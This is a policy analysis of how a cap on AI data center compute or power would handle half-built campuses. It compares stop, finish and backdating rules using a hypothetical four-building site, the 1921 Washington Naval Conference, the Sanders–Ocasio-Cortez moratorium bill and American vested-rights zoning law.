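# AI data centers under construction when a compute facility cap takes effect

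## What a facility cap has to decide about half-built AI campuses

A facility cap is a legal limit on the computing capacity or electrical power of one AI data center site. No country has one in force. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Under these proposals, governments would control the hardware, because the most capable systems need very large numbers of specialized chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. The outright limits it lists are 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Licensing or monitoring would start lower, at thresholds from 16 H100s to 10¹⁸ operations a second.

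American states have begun to treat data centers differently by size. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, reports thresholds of 50 megawatts (MW) in New York and 20 MW in Maine, and a proposed threshold of 100 MW in Delaware. Some local governments have also frozen new permits. A standing limit on how much compute one site may run would go further than either, and it would take effect during a construction boom. Some campuses would be half built, others would be partly running, and their owners would be waiting for chips they had ordered. Whoever writes the cap would have to decide which of these campuses may be finished.

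A facility cap first has to define a site. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images and permits, treats neighboring buildings as one data center if they house AI chips and share a hardware owner or operator. It generally counts buildings as neighboring if they are less than 10 km apart. If a law counted each building separately, a company could build four 250 MW halls side by side without exceeding a 500 MW cap.

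Power also needs a definition, because the servers' own capacity, usually called IT power, leaves out cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates that these add 20 to 50 percent, so a site with 500 MW of IT power needs 600 to 750 MW at the meter. From here on, a site's megawatts are IT power unless otherwise stated.

### From bare land to running chips

A campus that draws a gigawatt (1,000 MW), the output of a typical nuclear power plant, goes through roughly eight stages that overlap a good deal: acquiring land, getting permits, laying foundations, building the shell, connecting to the grid, energizing the site, installing racks, and running chips.

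Land and permits have the least predictable timing. Getting from a land purchase to a delivered data center can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Permitting went very differently for two campuses meant for OpenAI. The project in Abilene, Texas, received its initial permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*. In New Mexico, the developer applied for air permits in November 2025 and hoped to be operating by the end of 2026. The state ordered a public hearing, the developer replaced its planned turbines with fuel cells, and then the gas pipeline became subject to a full federal review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus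 to get its first power in 2029.

Foundations and the shell (the walls and roof, with no equipment inside) are the part that satellites can see, but Epoch AI does not date them separately. Its milestones are the start of visible land clearing or construction, the first sign of live operation, and the day a campus passes 1 GW of total facility power. Individual projects give some idea of the pace. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a Texas developer that broke ground on a 50 MW phase in November 2025 and had not started the shell by June 2026. In New Jersey, the shell of the cloud company Nebius's first 50 MW building went up remarkably fast, but the cooling and electrical work was slow. The developer had promised delivery in four months and took ten or eleven, which the analysts still call very fast by industry standards.

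Epoch AI assumes that interior fit-out, rack installation and networking take 150 days after the roof is on. It makes its estimate later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing when the roof goes on.

Grid connection proceeds in parallel with this work and often takes longest. Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook*, citing the property firm CBRE, reports that it takes two to four years in core American markets. Lichtenberg cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of five to seven years in some regions. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, on average. Builders who don't want to wait install gas turbines on site. For a 100 MW data center in the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 18 months from project approval to first operation with on-site power and 30 months with a grid connection. Reaching full capacity then takes about another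 year. Their average time to first operation across the two power options is 24 months, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany.

The American estimates are deliberately cautious. Epoch AI's data on 20 American projects, most of them far larger than 100 MW, gave averages of 13 and 25 months, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues lengthened both because connection queues have grown and because the database may favor unusually fast projects. Other published figures vary. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites the data firm Sightline Climate for typical build times of 12 to 18 months, while GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years. The figures differ partly because some researchers count from the announcement and others from land clearing. Phillips-Robins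 and colleagues use whichever date they can find, preferring the announcement. A law that depends on a project's start date needs to define that date carefully, since even specialists with satellite images do not agree on it.

A building is energized once it can draw power from a live supply, whether or not it contains chips. At Abilene, the first phase, 147 MW, reached this point in thirteen months. The same source also reports an estimate of sixteen months from the start of construction until that phase was operational. It does not explain the difference, but going from live power to working computers could plausibly take a few months.

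Chips are installed last and account for most of the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that IT equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an AI data center. A campus can therefore look nearly complete from above when its owner has spent less than a third of the eventual total.

Large sites go through these stages repeatedly, because most big projects are phased campuses, where the owner builds and switches on one building or one block of power at a time. The usual unit for comparing them is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had no capacity running in June 2025, about 130,000 H100-equivalents that September, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. It has since passed a million. On nearly any day in that period, an inspector would have found both working and unfinished halls on the site.

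### How much is being built

North America had 66 GW of data centers under construction in mid-2026, with 95 percent of it already committed to a user, according to Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026), a release from the property firm JLL. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) counts 7,481 MW under construction in eight main markets, about 69 percent of the 10,903 MW of existing supply there.

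Much of the gap between JLL's figure of 66 GW under construction and CBRE's 7.5 GW comes from geography. JLL places 77 percent of construction in newer markets such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana, which are outside the eight markets CBRE covers. The two firms probably also differ in how they count the sites that technology companies build for themselves, of which JLL reports 28 GW in progress.

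The figures for Asia Pacific are smaller. Foo (2026), in *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*, reports 4.8 GW under construction and 21.7 GW planned. Cushman & Wakefield's *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World* reports nearly 31.7 GW under construction worldwide in 2025, less than half of JLL's later figure for North America alone. Some of that difference comes from growth and some from differing definitions, so these totals are reliable to little more than an order of magnitude. They also include ordinary data centers that an AI cap would not cover.

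The large AI sites are easier to identify. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, listed as updated in November 2026, covers 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI and has 1,246 MW and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Four more sites exceed 600 MW. Future sites are expected to be larger. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion campus would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Hyperion had nothing running in April 2026, so if a cap had been written that month, the site projected to be the largest on the list would still have been under construction.

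Analysts disagree about how much of the announced pipeline is being built. Sightline Climate found in February 2026 that up to 11 GW due that year showed no signs of construction, Axios reported. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis respond that Sightline also undercounts the work in progress, since the two biggest builders alone have more under construction than the 5 GW Sightline counts for the entire United States. SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset, which is a reason to discount its criticism slightly. Neither firm puts much trust in announcements. The Texas grid operator was assessing over 410 GW of connection requests in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Most of those data centers will never be built, so a place in the queue is poor evidence that a project has begun.

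### Four dates

People tend to speak of the day a cap "takes effect" as if there were only one. There can be four:

- the announcement, when a government makes its plan public;
- the signature, when a president signs the bill or states sign the treaty;
- the cut-off date, the day on which a site's state decides whether it is exempt from the cap;
- entry into force, the day the cap begins to bind.

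An emergency decree could put all four dates on the same day. A treaty could spread them over years, because signatories normally have to ratify it before it binds them. Unlike the other three, the cut-off date can be any day the drafters choose, including one before the announcement.

The months between signing a cap and its cut-off date matter because construction is so quick. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had no capacity running in early September 2025, about 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October, and about 560,000 by early April 2026. If a government had signed a cap that September, with entry into force and the cut-off date both set for April, the site would have had nothing running at signature and been one of the largest AI data centers in the world by the cut-off date. Owners who expect such a date also have a reason to join a rush to build, in which companies bring forward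 construction or purchasing in order to qualify before the cut-off.

### Stop, finish or backdate

Drafters have three main rules to choose from.

Under a stop rule, work on anything above the cap ends on the cut-off date, however much the builder has spent.

A finish rule gives the builder a completion right, which is permission to finish a project begun before the cut-off date even though it will exceed the cap. To get this right, the builder must have performed a qualifying act in time, such as filing a complete permit application, pouring a foundation or paying for a chip order. Zoning law has long had a similar protection called a vested right, which lets a builder finish a project under the rules that applied when officials approved it or when work began. Some treaties have also exempted construction already under way.

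Backdating still lets companies finish data centers they started before the cut-off date, but it sets that date before the cap was announced. Starting work in response to the announcement therefore doesn't give a company the right to finish.

The differences are easier to see on a single hypothetical campus, where the government caps the site at 500 MW and the owner is putting up four buildings of 250 MW each. On the cut-off date, building A is running. Building B is energized, with half its racks running. Building C is a finished shell without power; its chips are on order and the owner has paid a deposit. Building D is only foundations, and the owner has only a non-binding agreement with a chip supplier. Contracted chips are those a buyer has ordered but not yet received, so C has some and D, on most readings, has none.

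The size of this campus depends on what one counts. The last column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ratio of 10 MW to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| What counts | Buildings | Megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running chips | A and half of B | 375 | 375,000 |
| Energized capacity | A and B | 500 | 500,000 |
| Finished buildings | A, B and C | 750 | 750,000 |
| Everything begun | A, B, C and D | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

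Under a stop rule, the owner has 500 MW if B may fill its empty racks, or 375 MW if the rule also bars installing chips. Under a finish rule, the owner has 750 MW if a building needs a completed shell to qualify. If a poured foundation is enough, the owner has the full gigawatt, twice the cap. If the test is a paid chip order, C qualifies but D does not, even though D's foundation has been poured. With a cut-off date a year or two earlier, C and D might both have been bare land, and the owner would keep only A and B.

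The buildings also differ in how soon they could start computing. B needs more racks. C could be running about five months after its power and cooling equipment arrives, if Epoch AI's 150-day allowance holds, but it might wait years for grid power. D is probably a year or more away, even with its own turbines.

The chip column uses the H100's ratio of 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, but newer chips do more calculation for the same electricity. Among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database, dividing capacity by IT power gives about 1,240 per megawatt at Abilene and 1,180 at Colossus 2, but only about 790 at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips. So 500 MW could support roughly 390,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chips used.

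Computing per megawatt also rises over time. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. These trends imply about 40 percent more computing per megawatt each year at the largest sites. A cap in megawatts would therefore allow more computing whenever an owner replaced old chips with new ones, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume happens every four years. A cap in H100-equivalents would keep the limit on computing fixed, but the permitted computing would fit in smaller and smaller buildings, so an owner with a half-finished gigawatt shell would have less and less use for that space.

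A 500 MW cap is generous compared with the published proposals. It corresponds to about 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is five times the looser of the two outright limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list and fifty times the stricter one. Building A alone would exceed both of those limits.

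## The case for stopping construction where it stands

Supporters of a stop rule can argue that stopping construction wastes less money than closing a data center after it opens. The owner of an unfinished hall has usually not yet paid for the chips, so stopping work on an empty shell wastes at most about 30 percent of the planned spending, plus any deposit the chip supplier keeps. The chips can go to a site below the cap. If the government lets the hall open, closing it later would cut off paying customers who rely on its machines, and the owner would have several times as much to lose.

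An exemption can also last a long time. If computing per megawatt kept rising at its recent pace, a campus with a right to a gigawatt of power could replace its chips after four years and do nearly four times as much computing in the same halls. The few campuses that were largest on the cut-off date would keep adding computing capacity, while new sites would be held to the cap.

If one company or country may finish an oversized site, its competitors will ask to finish theirs, or to start new ones. This happened at the Washington Naval Conference in 1921, when Japan insisted on keeping the battleship Mutsu, which the United States had counted as unfinished and wanted scrapped. In exchange, the United States was allowed to finish two battleships and Britain to build two new ones.

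### Hughes's offer to scrap unfinished battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships to compete with one another. On 12 November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, presented a plan for all three to stop at a conference in Washington. He wanted them to scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). Many of those were old. The new ones are more like a half-built data center campus, and the American proposal, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), describes how far work on them had progressed.

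| Navy | New ships to give up | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 13 under construction, 2 launched |
| Britain | 4 | Not laid down, some money spent |
| Japan | 7 | 1 launched, 4 under construction, 2 with only some material assembled |
| Japan | 8 more | Planned only |

The United States made the most expensive offer. It had already spent more than $330 million on the fifteen ships it would give up, and some were 60 to 80 percent complete or further along. Britain would give up 172,000 tons of planned ships, and Japan nearly 290,000 tons of ships it had begun or gathered material for. Hughes admitted that the three governments would lose heavily by abandoning these programs. But he argued that if the ships went ahead, rivals would build others to match them, because "one program inevitably leads to another." He also thought no navy should make the sacrifice alone.

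The obvious alternative was a building holiday that let existing work continue. The Spectator (1921) remarked that America instead wished to "antedate" the holiday so that it would cover ships already on the slipways.

Hughes proposed stopping construction of the most important warships but letting navies finish aircraft carriers and smaller surface warships if they had laid the keel by 11 November 1921. That was the day before he spoke, so nobody could rush to meet the cut-off. A facility cap could divide sites in the same way, stopping the very largest campuses and letting those only slightly above the cap finish.

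A stop rule also tends to keep builders in their current order, which Japan disliked. Hughes proposed a ratio of 10 capital ships each for the United States and Britain to 6 for Japan, and the Japanese delegation wanted slightly more. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*, a telegram from that November, Hughes described the choice as "competition in production or stopping where we are." He had based the ratio on existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships, and he wrote that the true ratio by that measure was closer to 10 to 5.

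The United States therefore got credit in the ratio for ships it was about to destroy. If an AI treaty set a total for each country as well as a cap on each site, a government that gave up half-built campuses could similarly ask negotiators to credit the finished part toward its national share. That would make stopping easier to accept, though it would also reward whoever had built fastest.

### The Mutsu

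Hughes's plan let each of the three navies keep one recently completed ship of the newest kind, so it depended on which ships were complete. He had listed the Japanese battleship Mutsu as launched but not yet complete. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned her, according to a November 1921 cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. If so, she was in the same position as the one new American battleship that Hughes proposed to keep.

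The Japanese had a case that the Mutsu was finished. According to WW2DB, a hobbyist database, the ship joined the Sasebo naval district on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before the speech. That doesn't prove that every fitting was in place, but it suggests the Mutsu was more than a hull.

The dispute had deadlocked the conference by the end of November, according to Navy General Board, a site for naval enthusiasts. Admiral Kato, who led the Japanese delegation, then accepted the ratio but pleaded to keep the ship because feeling about it in Japan was so intense. Hughes gave way on 13 December after a long meeting with Kato and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, according to a press report from the next day on Papers Past. Balfour's condition was that the ratio stay the same.

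With the Mutsu, Japan had two battleships of the latest design, which reflected the lessons of the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Hughes said in an official statement, carried in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, that to keep the ratio the United States would finish two of its own, the Colorado and the Washington, which were about 90 percent complete. In return it would scrap two older ships, the North Dakota and the Delaware.

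Britain had only one comparable ship, the Hood, and nothing half-built to finish, so it got permission to start two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each. Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons the following May that the government had been ready to build none, provided that the other powers accepted the American plan without changes (Hansard, 1922). Once Japan insisted on the Mutsu and the Americans on their two ships, he said, Britain had "no alternative" but to build. The member who had asked the question pointed out that Britain would spend only £127,040 on each ship that year and could easily wait, but the government went ahead.

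According to Navy General Board, the final treaty permitted five more battleships than Hughes's opening offer, all because of the dispute over the Mutsu. By the treaty's figures, those five ships total as much as 169,000 tons. Total tonnage changed much less because the deal also retired older ships. The British total was even due to fall, from 580,450 tons to 558,950, once two new battleships replaced four old ones. But the exception added modern ships, which the navies feared most. An AI treaty that let an owner finish a new hall in exchange for closing an old one could similarly keep total megawatts steady while the newest chips became concentrated at the largest sites.

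This is good evidence that one exemption leads to others when rivals are watching closely, but weaker evidence that Hughes should have refused. The press report of 14 December describes Japan's acceptance of the ratio as unconditional, which suggests that he might have held out and still had a treaty. But the deadlock was real, and ending it meant exempting five ships in a settlement that scrapped dozens. The three governments also owned their warships and could order the shipyards to stop, whereas most AI campuses belong to private companies that answer to lenders and customers as well as governments.

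Hughes would have had less trouble with a better definition of a completed ship. A stop rule needs a test for when a project is complete, just as a finish rule needs one for when it has begun. Hughes could have used commissioning, sea trials or the installation of the last gun. The drafters of a compute cap could use live power, installed chips or the first paying workload. If they don't choose a test, owners of nearly finished halls will claim that they are complete, as Japan did with the Mutsu.

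### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The closest thing to a stop rule for AI data centers is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026. It would halt construction across the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. The Office of Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that more than 100 local communities had already enacted their own moratoriums.

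Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced by Bernie Sanders, construction or upgrading of "new or existing" AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" from the date of enactment. The word "proceed" covers work in progress. The section heading refers to new data centers, and a lawyer might cite that to argue for an exemption, but the operative sentence is fairly plain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same clause. Early reports were less clear about sites already begun. On the day Sanders introduced the bill, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted a text that covered "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects." Under that wording, an owner with poured foundations could have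 argued that his project was no longer new.

Neither version exempts projects based on permits, money spent or work completed, and neither mentions compensation. If the president signed the bill, it would take effect that day, which would also be the cut-off date. Builders couldn't qualify for anything by hurrying after it became law, although those who expected it could still hurry to finish beforehand.

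The definition of a data center covers buildings, equipment and even server racks on one site, or on connected sites under common control, if the owner uses them to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any such site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or at least 20 kW of power for a single rack. Counting connected sites together keeps owners from avoiding the cap by splitting a campus into several small buildings, at least where the plots touch or connect.

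The bill, however, sets no maximum size, so it isn't a facility cap. A gigawatt campus that was already running could keep operating, while a half-built 25 MW hall with liquid cooling would have to stop construction. A cap with a stop rule would do nearly the reverse, limiting the large campus and leaving the small hall alone.

Enforcement looks weak for a measure this broad. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the text sets no fine for continuing to build. A company that expected Congress to end the moratorium soon might decide the risk was worth taking.

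Industry objected immediately. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would ration digital services, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and hurt American competitiveness. Its supporting figures, 4.7 million jobs and $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, cover American data centers of every kind, so they are weak evidence about AI sites in particular. The competitiveness objection is harder to dismiss, since Hughes shared the concern and did not ask his own navy to stop alone. To address it, the sponsors propose banning exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. That might slow foreign builders who depend on American hardware, but it would not stop a country that made its own chips.

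The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee in March. That month, the Associated Press judged that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

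### A stop rule on the example campus

On the hypothetical campus with a 500 MW cap, building A is running, B has power and half its racks, C is an empty shell, and D is only foundations. The moratorium bill would treat the four buildings as one existing data center because they share a site and an owner. Work on C and D would end. Work on B would probably end too, since the bill's definition of a data center includes server racks and installing more of them looks like construction. The owner would be left with 375 MW. A would keep running, but the owner could not upgrade its chips, which would limit growth in computing per megawatt. It is unclear whether replacing a failed chip counts as upgrading.

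The naval treaty covered this last point more carefully. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), froze the three powers' fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, but allowed the customary repair and replacement of worn-out weapons and equipment. It also let Britain finish the armor changes it had suspended on one battle cruiser, the Renown. A facility cap will need similar clauses because chips fail regularly.

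A stop rule written for the cap could be more generous than the bill and let the owner fill B. Either way, C and D never open. They make up half of the planned campus, but the owner has spent very little on them by comparison. If the four buildings cost about the same and the shell of C is at most 30 percent of the building's final cost, the waste on C is at most 7.5 percent of the cost of the whole campus. D's foundations and the deposit on C's chips would add to that. Some of the American battleships, by contrast, were more than 80 percent complete.

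The comparison supports a stop rule less well when several owners are involved. A stop rule in April 2026 would have left Elon Musk's company with Colossus 2, already one of the biggest AI sites in the world, and Meta with an unfinished Hyperion. The difference would have had nothing to do with safety, only with Meta having started later or chosen to build something that took longer. Hughes reduced the same unfairness between countries by counting unfinished ships toward the ratio between their navies. A cap on single sites sets no such ratio, so it can't give credit for unfinished construction in this way.

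How much the rule would improve safety is also debatable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. It warns that AI hardware is more likely to spread the longer an agreement is delayed. That favors stopping construction, since each extra hall holds more chips for inspectors to find and monitor. Yet the 375,000 H100-equivalents already running on the example campus could, at their full theoretical speed, perform 10²⁴ operations in about 45 minutes. Leaving C and D empty would therefore not prevent the owner from exceeding the threshold, and someone would still have to monitor how A and B were used.

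### Whether a stopped site can restart

Critics of a stop rule can argue that it only postpones the problem. The foundations, the shell and any grid connection remain, so the owner could resume work later. If a government left the agreement, or a new government repealed the law, the stopped campuses would give the country a head start.

The negotiators in Washington had the same worry, so they required more than an order to stop. Under the treaty, a navy had to make each condemned ship unusable in combat by sinking it, breaking it up or turning it into a target. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the navy had to remove or destroy the ship's guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio, along with either the conning tower and side armor or the main engines. It then had another year to finish disposing of the ship. The treaty also prohibited turning a condemned ship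 back into a warship.

The American navy abandoned the battleship Washington even though Hughes's own statement had described her as about 90 percent complete. The treaty as signed let the United States complete two ships without specifying which, and it finished the West Virginia instead. The navy struck the Washington from its list two days after the signing in February 1922, eighteen months before the treaty came into force. It sank her as a target in November 1924, which ruled out resuming construction.

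There was one large exception. To save money, each navy could convert two condemned ships, finished or not, into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, above the normal carrier limit of 27,000. These carriers still counted toward a national total, and two of the largest size would have used almost half of the American allowance of 135,000 tons. So an owner could save part of its investment by converting the hull to another use, but only within another limit.

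A stopped AI hall could become an ordinary data center in much the same way. But this conversion would be far easier to reverse, because the power supply and much of the cooling would stay in place and the owner would only have to bring in AI chips. Removing the chips is therefore a weak safeguard. Removing the large transformers would probably delay a restart for longer, because replacements take so long to arrive, though an owner with its own gas turbines might need fewer of them. Inspectors would also have to look for spares. Hughes's original proposal barred navies from making hull sections, engines or guns before they had authority to build a replacement ship, and a cap could similarly restrict stockpiles of power equipment.

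The moratorium bill does not require dismantling. Construction on a stopped campus could not resume until Congress passed another law expressly ending the moratorium, and Congress would first have to ensure, among other things, that affected communities could approve or reject any further construction. The owner of C might then have a nearly finished building that the town had voted against completing. But Congress could also repeal the whole act with an ordinary vote, and C would still be standing.

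## The case for letting approved projects finish: vested rights in zoning law

The owner of building C, with a finished shell and an order to stop, would probably sue. If the order came from a town's zoning change rather than a legislature's cap on compute, the owner would have a fair chance of winning under American law by claiming a vested right to finish under the old rules. A finish rule for a facility cap would borrow this idea and raise the same long-disputed question of how much a builder must have done to earn the right.

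### How a builder earns the right

Under the usual American test, a builder has a vested right to finish a project if it holds a valid permit, has spent substantial sums in reliance on that permit, and has acted in good faith.

The permit must come before the spending because it is the government's consent to this particular project. A builder who spends money before getting a permit risks being refused, while one who spends afterward is relying on the town's decision and has a better claim to protection. The good-faith requirement excludes builders who know the rules are about to change and rush to pour concrete first. Under the pending-ordinance rule, even a published proposal to change the rules can count against the builder.

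Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "substantial". A court can compare spending with the project's total cost or consider the amount alone. It can count engineering fees and deposits, or only work on the ground. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that states differ on when rights vest.

A strict version of the test counts only physical work. According to Legal 500, courts in some states have held that owning the land and holding a permit is not enough to support a claim for compensation, and that the claim becomes viable once the owner has also invested in physical development. On an AI campus, that means at least clearing the land and pouring foundations.

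This suits data centers badly because, as Legal 500 points out, their developers spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements before site work starts. Utility agreements are becoming especially expensive. Virginia customers who sign from January 2027 must commit for 14 years and may have to pledge as much as $1.5 million per megawatt, according to *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), an analysis by the energy research firm Rystad Energy. The owner of a planned 250 MW building might therefore have to pledge $375 million before pouring any concrete. Under a strict rule, none of these commitments would give the owner a right to finish the project.

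Early vesting holds a project to the rules in force on the day the builder files a complete application. The builder pays only for drawings, studies and fees before gaining protection, and nobody has to argue about whether the spending was substantial. But cheap applications attract speculators, as they have in the Texas grid queue. The queue grew from 233 GW to 474 GW in six months, according to *Техас приостанавливает выдачу разрешений на новые дата-центры*, a Russian-language NEWSru.co.il article on the state's pause in data center permits.

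A legislature can reduce the speculation by requiring a refundable deposit with each application for exemption from the cap. Thailand requires a bank guarantee of about $134,000 per megawatt from industrial power customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts*. The customer gets half back after using 50 percent of the power it requested and the rest after using 70 percent. At that rate, the deposit for the hypothetical campus's full gigawatt would be about $134 million, which would deter a speculator but probably not a company about to fill the halls with chips.

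Legislatures can also specify by statute which act qualifies a project for protection, so that courts need not weigh each builder's spending. According to Legal 500, courts usually defer to a legislature that sets a general rule but examine the evidence more closely when a board decides one applicant's case. If a facility cap required an agency to exempt anyone who had spent "enough", each refusal could lead to a separate lawsuit. A rule exempting any building with a complete foundation by a fixed date would leave less to dispute.

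Another possibility is a contract in which the government promises to hold the rules steady for a number of years and the builder gives something in return. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client alert from the American law firm WilmerHale, describes a related proposal by Michigan legislators. Their bill would bar local site plan approvals and grid connections until a data center operator signs a binding agreement with the community on matters such as local hiring, water use and who pays for infrastructure. If a cap's drafters used such an agreement as the qualifying act, what a builder had to give in return for a completion right would depend on what the government managed to negotiate.

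| Version | Qualifying act | What the builder pays for first |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Complete application | Drawings, studies and fees, plus any deposit |
| Usual | Valid permit and substantial spending in good faith | The above, then engineering, contracts or site work, depending on the court |
| Strict | Valid permit and substantial physical work | The above, then at least clearing and foundations |
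| Contract | Signed agreement with the government | The concessions in the agreement |

### Why protect the builder at all

Defenders of vested rights appeal first to fairness. They argue that the town reviewed and approved the plans, so if it now thinks it made a mistake, the builder should not bear the whole cost.

A related argument is that builders rely on their permits when they spend money they cannot recover. Concrete, trenches and a substation built for one site are worth little anywhere else. A permit that the town could withdraw at any moment would be almost useless, because builders need its protection during the months when they have spent the money but cannot yet use the building.

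The third argument is persuasive because of how lenders behave. A bank financing a two-year project wants to know that the rules will last two years. If they might not, it will charge more or refuse to lend, even for projects that everybody wants. A government introducing a facility cap would presumably still want smaller data centers, and their backers would notice how it had treated the large ones.

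These arguments are reasonably convincing for a builder surprised by the change, but less so for AI developers in late 2026. By August, the news outlet Heatmap had counted over 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers, according to Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. Congress also had a moratorium bill before it. WilmerHale advises developers to make moratorium risk a core part of their site checks, secure key permits, and document the money they spend in reliance on them. The advice is sensible, but a company that follows it is spending partly to create a legal claim. A court or agency reviewing the receipts later would find it hard to tell this spending from ordinary construction costs.

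The main objection to vested rights is that they protect whoever moved fastest. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months* reports SemiAnalysis estimates of build times. Most builders push to finish in 8 to 12 months. SpaceX took about five months for one expansion at Colossus 2 and is aiming for four at another site in Mississippi. If a government announced a cap with a cut-off date six months away, SpaceX might start on bare land and finish a building in time, while a competitor that started the same day would still be two to six months from finishing.

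Under a strict rule, SpaceX would have the stronger claim, although its building would be no less dangerous than the competitor's. It might be more dangerous, since a company in a hurry has less time to install safeguards that a regulator might later want. An early rule would treat the two companies alike if both filed on the same day, but it would exempt both of them and anyone else who could get an application in.

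Builders reply that speed is often a sign of commitment. A company that has poured foundations has shown it intends to build, while many companies in a connection queue never will. This is a good argument for requiring construction as evidence of intent. It doesn't explain why a company that intended to build but began later should lose out, or why commitment should be rewarded with permission to exceed a safety limit.

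### Counties that tried to stop data centers

American counties and towns have been testing these arguments. Most of their moratoria temporarily freeze permits, with the stated purpose of giving officials time to write permanent rules. None is a facility cap, but they raise the same question of whether projects already under way may finish.

The clearest vested-rights claim comes from Chatham County, North Carolina, where the developer ECO TIP West has sued to invalidate the county's moratorium. According to WilmerHale's summary of the complaint, the company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the project was a "use permitted by right". The company argues that this gave it vested rights under state statute, which the moratorium cannot override.

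These are allegations, and the county may dispute them. But "substantial" is a hard word to apply to projects this large. Eleven million dollars spread over 750 MW is less than $15,000 per megawatt. Per megawatt, the Thai guarantee would be about nine times as much, and Virginia's maximum collateral about a hundred times. If spending at the Chatham level were enough to qualify under a national cap, a large technology company could obtain completion rights for dozens of sites for less than it would spend on building one. A test based on a share of the total cost would avoid this, though officials and the developer would have to agree on the expected total.

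On 15 June 2026, the county council in York County, South Carolina, gave a first vote of support to a nine-month data center moratorium. The data center company QTS was already building in the Lake Wylie area, with plans for nine buildings. According to WSOC-TV's *How a nine-month data center moratorium in SC impacts projects under construction* (2026), a neighbor who welcomed the vote left the meeting wondering whether the moratorium would stop QTS. He and others wanted the county to clarify this.

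Under the usual vested rights test, QTS would have a strong claim to finish any building with a valid permit and substantial work behind it, and a weaker claim for buildings that existed only on the site plan. The council should have included an explicit clause on unfinished projects, because without one neither the neighbors nor the company's lenders can know what it has decided.

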